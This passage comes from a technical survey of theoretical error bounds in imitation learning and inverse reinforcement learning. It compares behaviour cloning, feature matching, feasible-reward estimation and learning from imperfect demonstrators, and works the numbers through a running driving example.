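In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), Syed and Schapire allowed the expert to choose actions at random. Their learner still picks one action for each state and time step, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability, at any step, that the expert takes a different action. They proved that the learner's loss is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2$, which is 2,000 in the running example.

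The square root appears because the same error rate can come from two sources. The learner may be entirely wrong in one per cent of states, or the expert may depart from its usual action one per cent of the time in every state. The proof separates these cases with a cutoff $c$. A state is good if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least $1-c$. At most a share $\varepsilon/c$ of the expert's states are bad, since otherwise the overall error would exceed $\varepsilon$. The proof then uses an intermediate policy that acts like the expert in good states and like the learner in bad ones. This policy differs from the expert only in bad states, so it loses at most $(\varepsilon/c)H^2$. The learner differs from the intermediate policy with probability at most $c$ in each state, so it loses at most another $cH^2$. Setting $c=\sqrt\varepsilon$ minimizes the sum.

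This is pessimistic when the expert is good. Suppose the expert tosses a coin between two equally good actions in every state. Any learner that picks one action is wrong half the time, but it loses nothing by always picking the same one of the two. For an expert whose value is within $\Delta$ of the best possible, Syed and Schapire therefore proved a second bound on the learner's loss:

$$4\varepsilon H^3 + \Delta.$$

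The second proof keeps the intermediate policy but compares it with the learner over whole drives. With probability at least $1-cH$, the intermediate policy takes the learner's action at every step of a drive. Otherwise, it earns at most what the best policy earns. Its value is therefore at most $(1-cH)$ times the learner's value plus $cH$ times the best value. If the intermediate policy is nearly optimal, the learner must be nearly optimal too. Setting $c = 1/(2H)$ gives the theorem.

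In the running example, the second bound is 40,000, twenty times the first. Leaving $\Delta$ aside, both formulas give $H$ at $\varepsilon = 1/(4H^2)$. The bounds are informative only below this error rate, where the second is smaller. At a horizon of 100, this requires fewer than one error in 40,000 decisions, whereas fewer than one in 100 is enough for an expert with a fixed rule.

### How many demonstrations a small error takes

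Since the error rate depends on the amount of data, the guarantees can also be expressed in terms of the number of demonstrations. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) expresses them this way for experts who follow a fixed rule that may differ between time steps. The table gives the learner's average loss after $N$ drives in a problem with $S$ states, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

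| What the learner has | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Expert drives only | $SH^2/N$ |
| Expert drives and the exact transition probabilities | $SH^{3/2}/N$ |
| A live expert who answers queries during the learner's own drives | $\mu SH/N$ |

Behaviour cloning achieves the first rate, and no method that uses only expert drives can improve on it in every problem. In the hard cases, a learner that reaches a state missing from the data has to guess what to do, and a wrong guess leads to a state that earns nothing and has no exit. Knowing the transition probabilities helps because the learner can simulate further expert drives through states where it has seen the expert's action.

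The third rate depends on recoverability, since $\mu$ is again the most reward that a learner can lose through one deviation if the expert then takes over. On an open motorway $\mu$ may be a few steps' reward, but on the cliff road it is nearly $H$, so the growth is quadratic again. Recoverability doesn't help a learner that has only recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that its loss can still grow with $H^2$, because recordings of good driving don't show how to recover from a mistake.

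Most drivers use the same rule at every step, however, and this makes cloning much cheaper. Foster and colleagues study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. Suppose the expert has a fixed rule and belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's loss after $n$ drives is at most

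$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward of a drive. With a reward at every step, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly. If the total reward has a fixed limit, the horizon disappears from the bound.

Their proof counts errors per drive instead of per decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once during a drive. This probability is the same on the expert's drives as on the learner's, because the two coincide up to the first disagreement. A drive without any disagreement adds no loss, so the loss is at most $Rp$. Learning theory bounds $p$ by a term of order $\ln|\Pi|/n$, and it guarantees no better bound for the average error per decision. Bounding the error per decision first, and then multiplying by $H$ to account for every step on which a mistake could occur, therefore gives a bound that is $H$ times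 larger.

On the motorway, with 729 situations and five actions, there are $5^{729}$ fixed rules. The formula then requires about 94,000 drives of 100 steps to guarantee a loss of at most 10 with 95 per cent confidence. If the rule could change at every step, the formula would require 9.4 million drives. Both figures come from treating every situation as unrelated to the others. For policies built from $d$ features shared across time, a term of order $d$ replaces $\ln|\Pi|$, up to logarithmic factors.

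The logarithmic loss is not essential when the candidate policies are deterministic. A policy that disagrees with the expert on a share $p$ of drives matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. Therefore, with the same confidence, any classifier that reproduces every demonstrated decision disagrees with the expert on a share of at most $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ of drives. This bound covers the classifiers in SCIRL and CSI if they make no training errors, but only when they are used as policies.

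The linear growth has two limits. If no candidate policy matches the expert and the best one errs in a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions, the loss can again include the full term $\varepsilon H^2$. If the expert chooses at random, the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. In the worst case it is of order $H\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, so the number of drives needed to reach a given loss grows as $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that even access to a live expert doesn't avoid this in general.

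Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to keep the total the same, the cloned policy's loss did not grow with the horizon. The loss grew when the task was to close a sequence of open brackets, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert and therefore a larger $\Pi$.

### Matching what the expert achieves

The loop that Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004 compares the results of driving instead of individual decisions. Suppose the true reward is $\theta^\top\phi$ with weights of length at most 1, and let $\bar\phi_E$ and $\bar\phi_{\hat\pi}$ be the average features per step on the expert's and the learner's drives. If these averages are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, then

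$$\text{learner's loss under } R_E = H\,\theta^\top(\bar\phi_E - \bar\phi_{\hat\pi}) \le \varepsilon H.$$

In the running example, the bound is 1 instead of 100, and it doesn't require knowing $\theta$. The bound also applies when the learner takes different actions from the expert, as long as the learner collects the same features.

Swamy and colleagues extended this argument in 2021 to any set of candidate rewards that contains the true one. They describe imitation as a game in which an opponent looks for the function that best separates the learner from the expert. If the opponent compares rewards on complete drives, the loss grows with $\varepsilon H$. If it can only compare action values in the expert's recorded states, as in behaviour cloning, the loss can reach the order of $\varepsilon H^2$. With a live expert and recoverability, the loss is at most of order $\varepsilon\mu H$. They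 prove matching lower bounds for the first two cases, so a better algorithm of the same type cannot remove the difference.

The linear bound for matching holds almost by definition, since a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ per step adds up to at most $\varepsilon H$ over $H$ steps. Making the gap small is harder, because the learner has to drive, or simulate driving with a model, and find a policy that does well on the whole journey. If every sequence of actions leads to a different place, five actions and 100 steps give about $10^{70}$ possible drives, whereas a cloner only has to consider five actions at each step of the expert's drive, or 500 options in total.

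Matching also doesn't make the cliff road safe for an inaccurate driver. Swamy and colleagues show that, without recoverability, an error rate of $\kappa$ per decision can lead to a performance loss on the order of $\kappa H^2$, whichever quantities the method compares. To keep the matching error at 0.01 over 100 steps, the learner may have to err in only about one in 10,000 decisions.

Swamy and colleagues proved in 2023 that starting practice runs in states from the expert's demonstrations can reduce the number of interactions needed in each round from exponential to polynomial in the horizon. But starting there can also make the error grow quadratically with the horizon again, because the learner practises in states that it might never reach by itself. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes these starts with ordinary ones.

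*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) identifies a condition, reward-agnostic approximate policy completeness, under which starting in expert states does avoid quadratic growth. Roughly, whichever candidate reward the algorithm tries, the learner's policies must be able to improve their actions in the expert's states almost as well as an unrestricted policy could. The learner need not be able to copy the expert exactly. For example, a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at a junction could still satisfy the condition if its policies handle the junction nearly as well.

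When the learner is much less able than the expert, the expert's states may be the wrong ones to start training from. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting states that the best achievable policy would visit helps, and their experiments on simulated robots support this.

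They also consider the case where this condition does not hold but the transition probabilities are known. Their algorithm STILE compares the visit frequencies of every policy in a finite set $\Pi$ with those of the expert. Its loss is at most $3H$ times the distance between the expert's visit frequencies and those of the closest policy, plus a term of order $H\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/N}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded state-action pairs. If $H = 100$ and the closest policy is at a distance of 0.01, the first term is 3. STILE uses demonstrations efficiently, but comparing all the policies can require a great deal of computation.

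### Finding every reward that fits

None of these methods has to return a reward that explains the expert. A separate line of theory tries to describe all the rewards that do, which it calls the feasible set. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, start from a formula of Ng and Russell's. In discounted form, every feasible reward can be written as

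$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s') - A(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state and $A$ is zero for the expert's actions and at least zero for the others. CSI's implied reward has this form when its classifier is perfect, with the top score as $V$ and the score gap as $A$. CSI therefore returns one member of the feasible set, while Zhao and colleagues estimate the whole formula for all choices of $V$ and $A$ at once.

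Their algorithm for recorded data is pessimistic, which means that it underestimates rewards where data are scarce. This removes the problem with the hard shoulder, where a reward that was slightly too high persuaded the learner to park. Suppose $\hat R$ never exceeds the feasible reward $R$ that it estimates, and the expert's value under $\hat R$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below its value under $R$. If $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat R$, then

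$$V^{\hat\pi}_{R} \ge V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat R} \ge V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R} \ge V^{\pi_E}_{R} - \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because $\hat R$ never exceeds $R$, the second because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat R$, and the third by assumption. The learner's loss under $R$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. The estimate has to be accurate only on the states and actions the expert visits, so the bound doesn't include the learner's concentration coefficient. CSI applies a crude form of the same idea when it assigns untried actions the lowest reward minus one, but nothing ensures that this value is below a feasible reward.

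The guarantee concerns the feasible reward with the same $V$ and $A$, and the data don't determine which $V$ and $A$ belong to the true reward. Setting both to zero gives the zero reward, which the algorithm estimates perfectly. Zhao and colleagues prove that the required number of recorded drives is polynomial in the size of the problem and in a coverage coefficient, and is nearly the smallest possible. The coefficient compares the states in the data with those visited by one chosen policy. If the data come from the expert and the chosen policy is the expert's, coverage is not a problem.

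Learning the feasible set becomes impractical in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that it can require at least one query to the expert for every state, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. In their example, each episode lasts one step, and the only feature marks one of two actions. If the expert takes the marked action in every state, any non-negative weight is feasible. If it takes the other action in just one state, only the zero reward is feasible. A learner that has missed one state therefore can't tell whether the feasible set contains all of these rewards or only the zero reward.

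Lazzati and colleagues instead measure fit by the expert's loss under the candidate reward, which avoids this sudden change. With a weight of 1 and 729 equally likely states, the exceptional action adds only 1/729 to the expert's average loss, so the reward still fits well. Apart from the choice of starting states, this is the loss that the SCIRL and CSI theorems bound.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the quantity directly. It first explores the environment without a reward. For each candidate reward, it then plans to find the best achievable value and subtracts the average reward that the candidate assigns to the expert's drives. Estimating the expert's value under one fixed reward to within 5, half the allowance for a total error of 10, takes 876 drives of 100 steps for a failure probability of 0.025. Exploration takes far more drives, with a worst-case rate of $H^3S|A|/\varepsilon^2$,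 or about 36 million for the motorway before constants and logarithms. If the guarantee must hold for every possible reward at once, the rate contains another factor of $S$. In problems with linear structure and $d$ features, the rate is of order $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$, however many states there are.

Someone with a simulator could use this approach to check a reward from SCIRL or CSI. In the two-state problem, SCIRL's theorem allowed a loss of 154 when the actual loss was zero, and one round of planning would have revealed this. With recorded data alone, the check may be impossible, because an action nobody has tried might lead to a state worth nothing or to one worth a great deal. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even data from infinitely many drives by the expert can't determine which. In that case, they report the lowest and highest loss consistent with the data.

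### Imperfect demonstrators

A perfect classifier reproduces an expert's bad habits along with the good ones. SCIRL and CSI then return a reward under which the bad habits are optimal, which satisfies the guarantees in their theorems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from several imperfect drivers, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. It keeps only the rewards under which every driver's shortfall stays within their limit, and linear constraints describe this set of rewards.

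Their first bound on the error concerns an unobserved ideal driver. Suppose some mixture of the observed drivers has visit frequencies within a total distance $D$ of the ideal driver's, and the average of their declared limits, weighted as in the mixture, is $\epsilon$. Under every remaining reward, the ideal driver falls short of the best policy by at most $D+\epsilon$. With $D=0.02$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.03. Values are averages per step, and the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1. The motorway has 3,645 pairs, so the average reward is about 0.0003, and 0.03 is small only if the reward is concentrated on a few pairs.

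A second bound applies even if the drivers are not close to the ideal, as long as each badly wrong reward is ruled out by at least one driver's limit. For example, a driver who is known to be nearly optimal but often uses an unusual lane is evidence against any reward that punishes that lane heavily. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where two standard methods for imperfect demonstrations, one based on maximum entropy and one on rankings, keep a fixed error even as the first bound approaches zero.

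These results depend on the declared limits. If a driver is worse than declared, the method may rule out the true reward. The bounds also treat the visit frequencies as known, so they don't determine how many drives each person has to record. A constant reward also passes every test, so the method needs further rules to exclude it.

### The bounds side by side

The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and, for SCIRL, exact feature expectations. "Learner's" means the learner's loss under the true reward unless the entry says otherwise, and "expert's" means the expert's loss under the learned reward. For CSI, the classification and regression errors both equal $\varepsilon$, $\Delta q$ is the score range, and $C$ is the coefficient of the policy optimal for the learned reward.

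| Method | Loss bounded | Where $\varepsilon$ is measured | Bound | $\varepsilon=0.01$, $H=100$ | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, expert with a fixed rule | Learner's | Decisions in the expert's states | $\varepsilon H^2$ | 100 | Expert drives |
| Cloning, any expert (Syed and Schapire) | Learner's | Decisions in the expert's states | $2\sqrt\varepsilon H^2$ | 2,000 | Expert drives |
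| Cloning, near-optimal expert (Syed and Schapire) | Learner's | Decisions in the expert's states | $4\varepsilon H^3+\Delta$ | 40,000 + $\Delta$ | Expert drives |
| Cloning, errors per drive (Foster and colleagues) | Learner's | Whole drives by the expert | $\varepsilon H$ | 1 | Expert drives |
| Learning from a live expert | Learner's | Decisions in the learner's states | $\varepsilon\mu H$ | $\mu$ | Environment and live expert |
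| Feature or reward matching | Learner's | Average reward or features on both parties' drives | $\varepsilon H$ | 1 | Expert drives, and a simulator or the dynamics |
| Pessimistic feasible rewards | Learner's, under the feasible reward being estimated | Reward along the expert's route | $\varepsilon H$ | 1 | Recorded drives that cover this route |
| SCIRL | Expert's | Decisions in the expert's states | $2\gamma\varepsilon C_fH^2$ | $198\,C_f$ | Expert drives and the results of other actions |
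| CSI | Expert's | Decisions and rewards in the expert's states | $\varepsilon H(\Delta q+1+C)$ | $\Delta q+1+C$ | Expert drives and the results of other actions |

GenPQR and CATY-IRL don't fit these columns because GenPQR's theorem bounds the error in the reward itself, and CATY-IRL estimates the expert's loss to whatever precision the user chooses.

An error of 0.01 is much harder to achieve in some rows than in others. A policy that errs in one per cent of decisions may make a mistake on every drive of 100 steps, so its error per drive can be 1 instead of 0.01. The rows with a value of 1 therefore apply to learners that have already met a stricter standard, through more data, more practice or a suitable set of policies, and don't show that the same classifier would drive better.

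### Where the classification-based bounds fall short

The theorems for SCIRL and CSI take the supervised errors as given. To find out how many demonstrations are enough, a user has to add a guarantee for the classifier and another for the feature expectations or the regressor, and both have to cover actions the expert avoids. Foster and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Lazzati and colleagues bound the number of trajectories needed. The GenPQR analysis also does this, for a particular classifier and regressor.

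Poor coverage also weakens these bounds more than it weakens the cloning bounds. If the expert spends one step in a thousand on the hard shoulder and the horizon is 100, $C_f$ is about 990 and SCIRL's entry in the table rises to about 196,000. If the expert never visits the shoulder, the entry is infinite. The cloning bound stays at 100 in both cases, which is just as uninformative. But it improves at a known rate as the classifier becomes more accurate, and rarely visited states cannot worsen that rate.

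The last two rows don't cover how well the learner performs under the true reward. On that measure, a user of SCIRL or CSI gets a stronger guarantee by using the classifier as the policy than by optimising the learned reward, at least while the environment stays the same.

### Where they are stronger

Matching methods have to improve a policy in every round, and CATY-IRL has to plan for every reward it checks. Their guarantees either assume this planning succeeds or include its error. SCIRL and CSI need no planning to find their reward, so on a large problem with an unreliable planner, the classifier's error rate may be the only quantity in these bounds that a user can control.

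CSI's theorem also lets the user choose the classifier and the regressor, so a better classifier improves the bound without a new proof. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, whereas the tabular rates for cloning and feasible sets grow at least linearly with it.

The two theorems also do not assume that the chosen class of models contains the right answer. The linear bound of Foster and colleagues requires the expert to be among the candidate policies, the matching bounds require the true reward to be among the candidate rewards, and Kim and colleagues assume correct limits for every driver. If SCIRL's features cannot explain the expert or CSI's classifier is too simple, the theorems still hold, but the classification error is larger. A user can measure that error on demonstrations held back from training, but cannot use them to measure how badly an assumption about the true reward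 is violated.
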